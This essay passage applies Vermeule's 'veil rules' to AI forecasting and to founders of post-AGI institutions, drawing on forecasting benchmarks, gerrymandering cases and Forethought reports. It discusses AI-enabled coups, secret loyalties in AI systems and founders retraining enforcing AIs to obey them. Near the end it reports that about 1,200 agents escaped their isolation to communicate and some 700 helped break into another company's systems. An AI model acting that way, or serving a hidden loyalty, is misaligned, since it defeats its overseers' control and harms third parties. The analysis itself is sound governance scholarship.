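Vermeule also rejects the other explanation, that ignorance does less harm in Congress than elsewhere. He agrees that the harm from ignorance explains why the Constitution doesn't contain many more veil rules. But he thinks it could explain any pattern of veil rules, because one can always assume that the harm is great wherever a rule is missing.

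His own explanation is that the framers feared an overactive Congress and a feeble president. Veil rules slow a legislature down, which the framers saw as a benefit. They left presidents free of such rules so that presidents would stay active, but this also meant that more of what presidents did would be self-interested.

This explanation is open to a similar complaint, since one can also assume that a branch needs energy wherever it has no veil rules. It has better support, because Madison and Hamilton wrote about energy in these terms, but it fits some powers poorly. Courts mostly had to wait for cases, as Vermeule acknowledges, so they had less activity to encourage. He suggests that the framers, influenced by England, didn't distinguish courts from the executive very clearly. The explanation also fits the pardon power poorly, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to encourage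 presidents to pardon their friends. The president's need for information seems to explain that power better, since he can't judge whether someone deserves mercy without knowing who the person is and what he did.

The imbalance between the branches also depends partly on how one counts the rules. The Constitution forbids changing a president's salary during his term, and Vermeule counts this as a limit on Congress because a statute sets the salary. He admits that counting this way may exaggerate the imbalance.

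Vermeule concedes that the original design may not suit modern government. Over the past century, Congress has given presidents and agencies broad powers to make law, so the design may now look "skewed in precisely the wrong direction". An agency that writes the rules for an industry is making law as a legislature would, and it often knows better than a legislature which companies will gain.

Ordinary statutes fill part of the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids them to treat similar cases differently for arbitrary reasons. Courts let agencies make retroactive rules only if Congress has clearly allowed it. But the act doesn't cover decisions the president makes personally, and Congress can amend it at any time.

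### Successors who can undo the rule

People who don't know who will benefit write moderate rules because the rules may later be used against them. They have less reason to be moderate if they expect their successors to reinterpret or repeal what they write.

Suppose a parliamentary majority is choosing between a harsh and a mild rule on expelling members. It would gain 10 now from the harsh rule. But its opponents have an even chance of winning the next election, and it would lose 30 if they won with the harsh rule in place. The mild rule avoids that expected loss of 15, which is more than the 10 the majority gives up, so the majority should choose the mild rule. Now suppose that the opponents, if they win, have a probability q of getting around the mild rule and expelling people anyway. The mild rule then avoids an expected loss of only 15(1 − q), and the majority does better with the harsh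 rule once q is above one third.

Vermeule points out that later abuse doesn't by itself spoil the original decision. If the majority wrongly trusts its opponents, it will still write a mild rule. The damage comes from expecting abuse, so a country can lose much of the benefit of its veil rules when its parties stop trusting each other, even if neither has cheated yet. Precise wording and a high threshold for repeal make abuse less likely, though they also make it harder to correct honest mistakes.

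There is some evidence that people stand by choices they made without knowing how they would be affected. PsyPost reports that in the 2023 experiments on principles for an AI system, participants who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. This is only mildly reassuring for constitutions, because successors did not make the original choice and have less reason to feel bound by it.

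### An enforcer outside the control of those it binds

Madison dismissed written limits on power as "parchment barriers" and put more trust in rivalry between institutions. Vermeule accepts that veil rules are parchment barriers. Someone must therefore enforce them against the officials they bind, and Vanberg (2021) notes in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole* that this is often an independent court.

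A constitutional ban on special laws will stop very little if the legislature decides whether a law is special, because legislators will know who benefits when they decide. Much the same happens if a court decides but the legislature can replace its members. The EU Court of Justice, whose members the Polish parliament couldn't remove, helped the Polish judges who faced early retirement.

Independence isn't enough to make judges impartial, since they usually know who will gain from a ruling and may have political preferences. Many people also think it undemocratic for unelected judges to overrule elected representatives. Vanberg considers this view fundamentally mistaken and draws on Buchanan's idea that a constitution gets its authority from the citizens who would agree to it.

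His defense is easiest to accept when a veil rule leaves judges with little to decide. A judge who applies a fixed delay to a pay raise usually needs to know only when the law passed and when the next election is, and doesn't have to say how much legislators should earn. A ban on disguised special laws gives her much more power because she has to decide whom the legislature was trying to help.

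## Whether predictive AI would remove the uncertainty

Even a well-enforced veil rule stops working if officials can predict whom their decision will help. The worry about AI is an argument with four premises:

1. Veil rules restrain selfish officials by keeping them uncertain who will gain.
2. AI forecasts will tell officials who will gain.
3. Officials will have those forecasts when they decide.
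4. Nothing else will hold them back.

If all four are true, AI will make veil rules useless. Vermeule wrote long before such forecasts existed, and his argument for delaying a rule's effect depends on officials' long-term interests being "inherently unpredictable".

The second premise covers several kinds of prediction. Software already predicts well who falls within a rule's terms, but there is weaker evidence that it can predict how people's interests will develop over years or who will hold power.

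### What a perfect forecast would leave in place

The first premise is too strong, because many veil rules do more than keep decision-makers uncertain. Even if legislators could foresee everything, their rivals could still avoid prison by obeying a new criminal law, and members of Congress would still have to face voters before collecting a raise.

Accurate prediction would most weaken rules that work only by hiding who will win. For example, a perfect forecast of the presidential election in September 2024 would have upset the JUDGES Act bargain as surely as the result did in November.

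### How accurate a forecast has to be

Even an imperfect forecast can do damage. In the model of the selfish official, raising her chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the harm she will accept per unit of good from just under 1 unit to just under 9. She will support a law that gives each winner $100 and costs each loser $300 once her chance of winning exceeds 0.75.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also uses. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0. If a forecaster's probabilities are reliable and she always gives one side or the other a chance of p, her average score is p(1 − p). A Brier score can therefore be converted into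 a value of p for the model.

| Brier score | Equivalent chance for the favored side | Harm that side tolerates per unit of good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 percent | just under 1 |
| 0.21 | 70 percent | about 2.3 |
| 0.101 | 89 percent | about 7.8 |
| 0.081 | 91 percent | about 10 |

The last two rows are real scores from October 2025 on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081. A legislator's questions are usually harder than ForecastBench's, so she shouldn't expect forecasts this accurate. But even a 70 percent forecast would more than double the harm she accepts.

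### Who falls within a rule's terms

Governments have had good predictions of this kind for decades. A tax and benefit microsimulation model, such as the European Commission's EUROMOD, starts with data on a sample of real households, each representing many similar ones. It calculates every household's taxes and benefits under current law and under a proposed law, and the difference shows who gains and who loses. These models are best at predicting immediate effects, because they usually leave out changes in how much people work. A majority that dislikes the result can change a threshold and run the model again.

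People who would lose from a law can use the same information to see that in advance. In 2017 Congress capped the federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. Legislators could see that this would cost the most in high-tax states, most of which voted Democratic. Eleven of the twelve House Republicans who voted against the final act came from New York, New Jersey and California.

Redistricting is a clearer case of a party benefiting from prediction. In 2011, three people working for Wisconsin's Republican leaders drew new State Assembly districts in a law firm's office. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2016) described their method. Their software showed the population of any area they selected, and they added a partisan score based on statewide races from 2004 to 2010. They gave drafts names such as "Assertive" and "Aggressive". They also listed twenty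 Republican incumbents who had given up friendly voters to help the party elsewhere and still had comfortable margins.

A professor then tested the maps by shifting the vote in every district by up to ten points either way. Under the plan the leaders chose, Republicans would keep 54 of the 99 seats with 48 percent of the vote, while Democrats would need 54 percent for a majority. The drafters expected Republicans to win 59 seats. Republicans won 60 in 2012 with 48.6 percent of the vote, and 63 in 2014 with 52 percent. The drafters didn't have to predict how popular their party would be, because they had found a map that would give it a majority across the whole likely range of vote shares.

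The drafters' districts were due to last ten years. In theory that should have restrained them, but one drafter saw it as a reason to take the advantage. He wrote in his notes for a meeting of Republican legislators, "The maps we pass will determine who's here 10 years from now."

North Carolina legislators told their mapmaker to use political data to secure ten Republican seats. When the map was challenged in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal judges can't decide whether a map is too partisan. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that such maps would get worse as data and analysis improved, GeekWire reported.

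### How interests change

The Wisconsin test moved every district by the same amount, so it could have missed a swing concentrated in one group of voters. Texas Republicans suffered such a swing in November 2026. The year before, they had redrawn five Democratic districts so that Donald Trump would have carried each by at least 10 points. According to Salon's *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (2026), they hoped for 30 of the state's 38 seats and got 24, one fewer than they had before. They won only one of the five redrawn districts and lost two of their own. One district they failed to win had backed Trump by 20 points.

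The Texas mapmakers had counted on Latino voters who supported Trump in 2024, but many of those voters went back to the Democrats. The prediction failed within two years, even though the state had detailed data on how these people had just voted. NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) describes similar disappointments in Florida, North Carolina and Alabama. Some Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, say the party would have done worse without its new maps. They may be right, since the fair comparison is with how the party would have done under the old maps in the same bad year.

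An official might instead ask a language model to simulate how different groups will react to a law. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets from surveys and experiments. The best model scored 40.80, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common and 100 is an exact match to the spread of human answers. Models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, which a party's strategist would most want to simulate. Larger models did better, so newer ones may have improved.

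Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, give reason for caution about newer models too. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer survey questions as people with given demographic traits. None predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method based on the same traits. The models also exaggerated how much identity determines opinion, and larger models did not fix this. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to 67 percent.

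A party that relied on such a simulation could repeat the Texas mistake of overestimating how loyal a group will remain. But the study covers only models that work from a short demographic description. A party with years of records on each voter could probably predict more accurately.

### Who will hold power

Some veils work only because decision-makers don't know who will hold power. Vermeule discusses the political scientist Joseph Bessette's suggestion that the original Senate had such a veil. State legislatures chose senators, and state politics was so turbulent that a senator early in his six-year term couldn't tell who would decide on his reappointment or what they would want. He therefore had to vote for some broader idea of the public good. Vermeule considers this a side benefit at most. A reliable forecast of state politics would have removed it.

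AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the test gave no good reason to think superforecasters were more accurate, though it doesn't prove they were equal. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

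*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the July result. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and worked largely alone, though they do better in teams. About half of the score comes from questions about data series such as stock prices, which suit software. The rest comes from questions on prediction platforms, and an AI system that can see a platform's current odds may copy them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given.

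Copying betting odds is a serious problem when comparing AI with people, but it matters less for veil rules, because an accurate forecast gives a legislator the same advantage whatever its source. If AI only repeats the odds, though, it adds nothing to what she could already look up. It would then matter mainly for obscure questions that nobody bets on, such as who will control a licensing board in six years.

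The time horizon is a bigger limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most ForecastBench questions resolved so far are short-term. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But 300 days is less than half of a House term, and some veil rules depend on uncertainty about the next decade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that researchers concentrate on short-term forecasts because they can't wait fifty years for results.

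Legislators also want to know how a particular rule would change their party's prospects. This is harder to forecast because it requires comparing a future with the rule to one without it. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year before the report. The institute is now studying this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game after changing one thing.

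AI may also make the future harder to predict. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts that forecast among their failures. If AI changes which jobs and industries matter, a legislator may struggle to tell what her supporters will want in ten years, even with better tools. For now, the second premise holds for who falls within a rule's terms and partly for the next election, but nobody has shown that it holds for the distant future.

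### When both sides have the forecast

Officials will probably have access to whatever forecasts exist. Astral Codex Ten estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Its article *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system took five minutes to answer a question about how common colds will be in 2040. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British company Mantic has already worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for future regulation.

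But opponents will have forecasts too, and they will react. Suppose a party has a 90 percent chance of winning an election if nobody publishes a forecast, but its opponents work harder the more confident a published forecast is. If its real chance is 0.9 − 0.4f, where f is the published probability, publishing 0.9 would cut that chance to 0.54 and make the forecast wrong. A forecaster who allows for the reaction can publish about 0.64 and be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the general point in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. In this example, though, the reaction brings the odds much closer to even, and the harm that the party tolerates falls from almost 9 to about 1.8.

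Shared forecasts may also lead to bargaining. Under the law that gives each winner $100 and costs each loser $300, a member of a party with a 90 percent chance of being on the winning side expects to gain $60, while a member of a party with a 10 percent chance expects to lose $260. If both parties must consent, the law fails. If the favored party can pass it alone, its opponents can still offer it something worth between $60 and $260 per member to drop the law, and both will be better off.

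That only works if the parties can make a deal and keep it. Democrats in Texas could only delay the new map, by leaving the state so that the legislature couldn't meet. California's Democrats then proposed a map aimed at five Republican seats. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Played with fire, got burned’* (2025) reports that the first version would take effect only if Texas went ahead, which was in effect an offer to leave both maps alone. Texas went ahead anyway, California dropped the condition, and its voters approved the map. The seats each party planned to gain largely cancelled out nationally, but each state ended up with districts designed to make some of its voters count for less.

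The fourth premise is therefore false where opponents have a veto or can make a credible threat, and close to true where a majority can act alone. Voters can still punish a majority, as they did in Texas, but Wisconsin's drafters chose a map that made this difficult.

### Remedies against prediction

A country could write its rules early enough that no one can forecast their effects. This suits events with a known date, such as the count of electoral votes. But a later majority with better forecasts can amend the rules unless they are hard to change, and making them hard to change also makes mistakes harder to correct.

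Longer delays have a similar drawback. Suppose an official's chance of being on the winning side is 0.9 today, and her advantage over even odds halves with every two years of delay. After six years, her chance is 0.55. If better forecasts double the halving time to four years, the delay must be twelve years to reduce her chance to 0.55. Vermeule objects that after a long delay, laws would be out of date when they took effect. This objection would also be stronger if AI made society change faster.

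A legislature could also forbid the use of forecasts. Iowa law bars the staff who draw electoral districts from using past election results, voters' party registration or incumbents' addresses, but the legislators who vote on the map can still work out whom it favors. In 2021, the state Senate rejected the staff's first map and accepted the second. A ban is easier to enforce on a few employees than on a whole legislature, especially when a legislator can run a forecast in five minutes on a private computer.

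No forecast can predict a fair lottery, so real lotteries are the strongest remedy, but the lottery must decide who benefits. Suppose Congress had drawn lots in December 2024 to decide whether the first new judgeships would start in 2025 or 2029. Republicans would have been sure of those seats if 2025 was drawn and would have had an even chance at them if 2029 was. The draw would only have halved their expected lead, from 25 seats to 12.5.

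Experts in the North Carolina case used a computer to generate 3,000 alternative electoral maps, and the legislature's map was more extreme than all of them. If a state generated maps this way and picked one at random, someone would still have to tell the computer how much weight to give to compact districts or undivided cities, and a party can predict which instructions will help it on average. The party could also repeal the lottery if it disliked the result.

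### Giving up uniform rules

Some legal scholars would welcome laws written with exact knowledge of whom they affect. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), argue that easier prediction will let lawmakers state only a goal, which software will turn into a "microdirective", a precise instruction for each situation, such as a speed limit that changes with the weather and traffic. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, in *Personalized Law* (2021), would also vary the rules from person to person, so a skilled driver might get a higher speed limit than a reckless one.

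The case for personalized law is that a uniform rule treats different people badly in different ways. A speed limit low enough for the worst driver wastes everyone else's time. But Hayek's chief safeguard was that lawmakers must live under the rules they make. A legislator who votes for a uniform limit of 50 must obey it herself, while under a personalized law her own limit might be 70.

Defenders of personalized law can reply that legislators would choose a formula, not individual limits, and that a formula can be as general as any statute. If they choose it before anyone applies it to real people, they still don't know who will benefit. But the data needed to run a personalized law would also let legislators test the formula on every citizen before they vote. They could check how it treats them and their donors, and adjust it until they liked the results. Since a few dozen facts can single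 out one person, a formula that uses thousands could contain a favor that no judge would detect.

An independent agency could withhold the data from legislators until they had set the formula's purpose, and then write the formula itself. Legislators would still be somewhat uncertain who would benefit, but the agency would know exactly whom each version of the formula helped.

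## Whether such rules could bind the founders of post-AGI institutions

An agency can keep data from legislators only if they can't abolish the agency, which usually means that a constitution protects it. People who design institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, may have no constitution above them. They would then be founders, writing the basic rules of a new political order, and they could write in advantages for themselves.

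### Who the founders might be

The founders could be a national government, a company, a coalition of states or the delegates to a constitutional convention. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how any of the first three might end up making rules for everyone. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI quickly led to systems far more capable than people, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy and disarm other countries. The project would then be a world government in practice, although nobody had planned it.

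Forethought admits this is speculative and depends on how fast and concentrated AI progress turns out to be. It considers a company the least likely to get that far, because its home government can watch it and take it over. A coalition of states would be harder for outsiders to stop, since it could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for and against such a project. A convention would look more like ordinary constitution-making, but its delegates would still depend on whoever controlled the AI systems.

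Self-interest matters more here than in Congress because founders have much more to gain. A legislator who votes herself a raise gains a few thousand dollars a year, while a founder might gain command of an automated army and a claim on most of the world's income for as long as the rules last.

Vermeule's veil rules bind officials inside a working constitution. Members of Congress can't repeal the Twenty-Seventh Amendment on their own, and judges they can't easily remove decide what it means. Founders, by contrast, write the rule, choose when it starts and may build the systems that enforce it. The French drafters who barred themselves from the next legislature in 1791 were also founders, but they depended on soldiers, clerks and voters. Any of these people might have refused to cooperate if the drafters had broken the rule.

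### Promises made before anyone has won

Nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, so some of the uncertainty that a veil rule is supposed to create already exists. Several proposals are designed to use this uncertainty before it disappears.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and that they make the promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. Their provisional scale works like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the slice from there up to 1 percent, 20 percent on the slice up to 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion for that year.

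The promise would cost a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits an estimated $649 million today, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. By the same arithmetic, it would cost a company with a 50 percent chance about $32 billion.

The clause O'Keefe and colleagues propose is at most a partial veil, and they don't describe it as one. Uncertainty lowers the expected cost of the promise without making the company impartial. A company that signs and then loses the race gets nothing back unless the winner has also signed, and even then it benefits only as part of the general public.

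Four years later, the clause was still not standard practice, and *Democratising AI* (2023) described it as a proposal that companies could adopt voluntarily. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives some theoretical reason for optimism. In its model of companies racing to build advanced AI, companies often gain by joining such a scheme and rarely want to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

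OpenAI's history with a similar promise is less encouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In 2025, when very large profits looked much more likely, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may have done well out of the exchange, but a company gives up much less than it seems to if it can renegotiate its promise once it sees the likely cost.

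In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea of a veil to the race to superintelligence. They argue that the United States and China could agree now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. They make the same argument about power within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people who later discover they could belong to such a group will resist any restriction on it.

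Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of the international case, in which the winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so a country with probability p of winning values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
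|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 percent | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99 percent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split is better for both countries than racing as long as the stronger country's chance of winning is at most about 92 percent. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal, even when the odds are already uneven. The odds may move back toward even, but that would add less to the gain than an equal move in the other direction would remove.

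The result depends on both sides agreeing about the odds. If each country believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. The result also depends on the leaders disliking risk. A leader who values every unit equally thinks a 50 percent chance of winning is worth 5,000.5 units, so she would refuse an equal split of 5,000.

Unlike Vermeule's delay rules, which try to create uncertainty about who will benefit, these deals rely on uncertainty that already exists, and they must still hold once it is gone. Forethought suggests that AI could help, for example through an enforcement body that the two countries build together, but is fairly unsure whether any of this would work.

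### Whom the AI systems obey

If AI enforces the founders' rules, the rules for the AI may matter more than the constitution. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. An AI workforce might be loyal only to an institution's leaders, some systems might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. All three would give people opportunities to seize power. The American framers tried to limit such opportunities by dividing power, but rules that keep decision-makers from knowing who will benefit would do little about them.

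Developers have begun to publish general rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also tells them to give Anthropic's interests no special weight, apart from considering legal, financial and reputational harm to the company. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to adopt the company's revenue as a goal.

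These rules are general because they treat the developer much like anyone else, but they don't put the developer behind a veil of ignorance. The developer knows who it is when it writes them, and it can change them in the next version. An instruction to obey the chair of the board would also be general in form, since it names nobody, but everyone would know who the chair was. A secret loyalty wouldn't appear in the published rules, so someone would have to examine the model to find it.

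MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution. They think systems that refuse to help with intensely power-seeking acts, even legal ones, would make it harder for anyone to concentrate power. The threshold for refusal is a good candidate for an early decision because people can more easily choose a sensible one when they don't know which president will give the order, much as Congress could agree on rules for counting electoral votes two years before an election.

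In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. One method he considers is to ask what they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. That could help founders who want to be fair, but a selfish founder can ignore the thought experiment.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, draws on Buchanan and Tullock to propose rules for AI agents that control things like heating on behalf of owners, tenants and others who share a building. He assumes that people choose the basic rules without knowing the future, including energy prices and the climate. The rules would bind every agent "regardless of who built it", and a separate system would block forbidden commands before they reached the equipment. But a landlord who can't predict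 energy prices still knows that she is the landlord, so she may still know which rule favors her.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) worries that AI evaluators may favor particular operators. His remedy is to record the reasons for the evaluators' decisions and allow independent appeals. None of the paper's seven principles depends on hiding who will benefit.

### A draft founding rule

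Vermeule's devices suggest a rule that founders could adopt for themselves:

1. No basic law may name a person or a firm.
2. No founder may hold public office for ten years.
3. Clauses that allocate power take effect after ten years.

The first part is a rule of generality, the second is a conflict-of-interest rule, and the third is a delay rule.

The first part is the easiest to evade. A clause could give control of the AI systems to "the organization that first trained them", which names nobody but can only ever fit one organization. The ban also doesn't cover countries, so a coalition could still give its own members permanent privileges. Extending the ban to countries would stop that, but it would also rule out some sensible provisions, such as the fixed share of the votes that Forethought recommends for each country in a coalition. Under a general formula based on population, a country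 could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens.

#### A founder who expects to keep power

A delay moderates an ordinary politician because she may lose the next few elections. But a founder whose organization runs everything in the meantime might still have a 0.95 chance of being on the winning side after ten years. The delay would hardly moderate her, since she would still tolerate almost 19 units of harm for each unit of good.

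The ban on holding office doesn't solve this problem, because she can rule through someone else. Until now, this has been risky because a placeholder can turn against the person who chose them, as Lenín Moreno did to Rafael Correa in Ecuador. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on other people to keep them in power. An AI system trained to be loyal to one person might be a much more reliable placeholder than Moreno was. The second part of the rule would therefore have to cover control of AI systems as well as public office, and someone would have to be able to check who really controlled those systems.

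#### A founder who controls the enforcing systems

This founder is bound by the rule only as long as she chooses to follow it. If the enforcing systems follow her orders, she can ignore the ten-year delay whenever she chooses. If they are supposed to refuse such orders but she can retrain them, she can first retrain them to obey her and then ignore the delay.

A rule could prevent this only if the systems were outside her control before she had a reason to break it. The enforcement body that Forethought describes would meet this condition if several parties built it together, none could change it alone, and each had verified that the others hadn't hidden anything in it. Ghoroghi raises the same problem for buildings, where someone has to audit the system that checks the other agents and correct it when it wrongly blocks a command.

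Taking control away from every founder creates a different danger, because AI agents could then command an army that no person could switch off. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorized way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Founders would be right to hesitate before giving similar agents that kind of power.

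#### A founder who expects a very long life

Suppose that advances in medicine let a founder expect to live for another 1,000 years. A ten-year wait would take up only 1 percent of her remaining life, compared with a quarter for someone who expects to live another 40 years. The wait would have to last 250 years to take up a quarter of hers. A ten-year wait could still matter to her if she is impatient. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, it reduces the value of holding power indefinitely by about 39 percent. At 1 percent, which may be more natural for someone with centuries ahead of her, it reduces that value by less than 10 percent.

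Although a long life makes delay a weaker constraint, it could make durability a stronger one. Politicians care little about their rules' effects in fifty years partly because they expect to be dead. This founder expects to be alive, and possibly out of power. If she has a 1 percent chance of losing power each year, she has only a 37 percent chance of holding it continuously for a century and a 5 percent chance of holding it for three centuries. She therefore has a strong selfish reason to write rules that protect people who have lost power. That reason disappears if AI lets her reduce the risk almost to zero. At a yearly risk of one in a million, she would have about a 99.9 percent chance of ruling for the whole 1,000 years.

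### Who governs during the ten years

Elster thought countries usually write constitutions when they urgently need them, and rapid AI progress would make waiting even more harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a century of intellectual progress compressed into the decade from 1925 to 1935. Under the draft rule, a division of power written before anyone had nuclear weapons or computers would have taken effect after both had transformed war and government. The delay would have kept the founders from knowing whom the division would favor, but also from knowing what a sensible division would look like.

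A shorter delay would reduce this drawback, but it would also reduce the founders' uncertainty about who will benefit. The founders could instead tie the delay to an event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. But the leading AI project would know before anyone else that the event was close, and might be able to hurry or postpone it. House leaders had a similar advantage when they held back the JUDGES Act until they knew who had won the presidency.

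Someone also has to command the AI systems on the first day. A clause assigning this command allocates power, so the draft rule would delay it for ten years unless the rule included an exception. That exception might matter more than the rest of the constitution, because ten years of control could be enough to make the delayed clauses irrelevant.

Existing governments could carry on, so nobody would have to choose a government for the purpose. This helps little if one government already controls the AGI, because it would have ten years to use it to its own advantage. A joint board on which each rival had a veto would block many good decisions when the world might need them quickly. Rivals could take turns, with a lottery to decide who goes first, but whoever went first might refuse to hand over power.

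Forethought favors an explicitly interim arrangement with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, because it expects people to design better institutions once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which started under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. The United States had a majority of the votes at first and accepted a limit of 40 percent in the permanent agreements, so a dominant founder did give up some control on schedule. But the United States could still rely on its own army and economy, and a country that gave up control of AGI might not be able to.

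Forethought also points out that whichever side is stronger when a temporary agreement expires can demand better terms. Both sides therefore have a reason to race for that position, and the agreement may collapse before it expires. The draft rule avoids some of this danger because its permanent clauses already exist and only have to take effect. It would need to forbid the interim government from changing those clauses or the systems that enforce them. It should also bar interim rulers from office afterward, since they would otherwise spend ten years preparing to stay in power.

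Settling the permanent clauses early is also risky, because some people understand what is at stake much better than others. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where every citizen received a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests, among other safeguards, capping how much of their future resources people can commit in advance, perhaps at 10 percent. Founders could similarly settle only a few rules early, such as a ban on one side disarming all the others, and leave the rest until people know more.

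### Rivals of similar strength

The draft rule is most likely to work when several groups could each end up in charge and none can yet defeat the others. Suppose two coalitions are writing a constitution together, and one proposes an emergency power that would harm the side without it three times as much as it would benefit the side that controls it. If the power starts at once, a coalition that is 90 percent sure of controlling it will push for it. If it starts in ten years, and each coalition is equally likely to be the stronger by then, both expect to lose on balance, so neither will want it even if it cares only about its own interests.

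The rivals can also enforce the rule against each other. According to Forethought, this kind of cooperation lasts only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future to value continued cooperation. Some breaches of the draft rule are easy to observe, such as a founder taking an office or a clause coming into force early. Secretly training a more powerful AI system is much harder to observe and could be decisive.

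A similar argument applies within each coalition. Its leader may expect to stay in charge, but most of the engineers, officers and legislators she depends on don't know whether they will still be in favor in ten years. They have good reason to want a rule that protects people who fall out with the leader, and they can insist on it while she needs their help. They will have much less bargaining power once AI can do their jobs, so they should insist before then, even if the rule seems premature.
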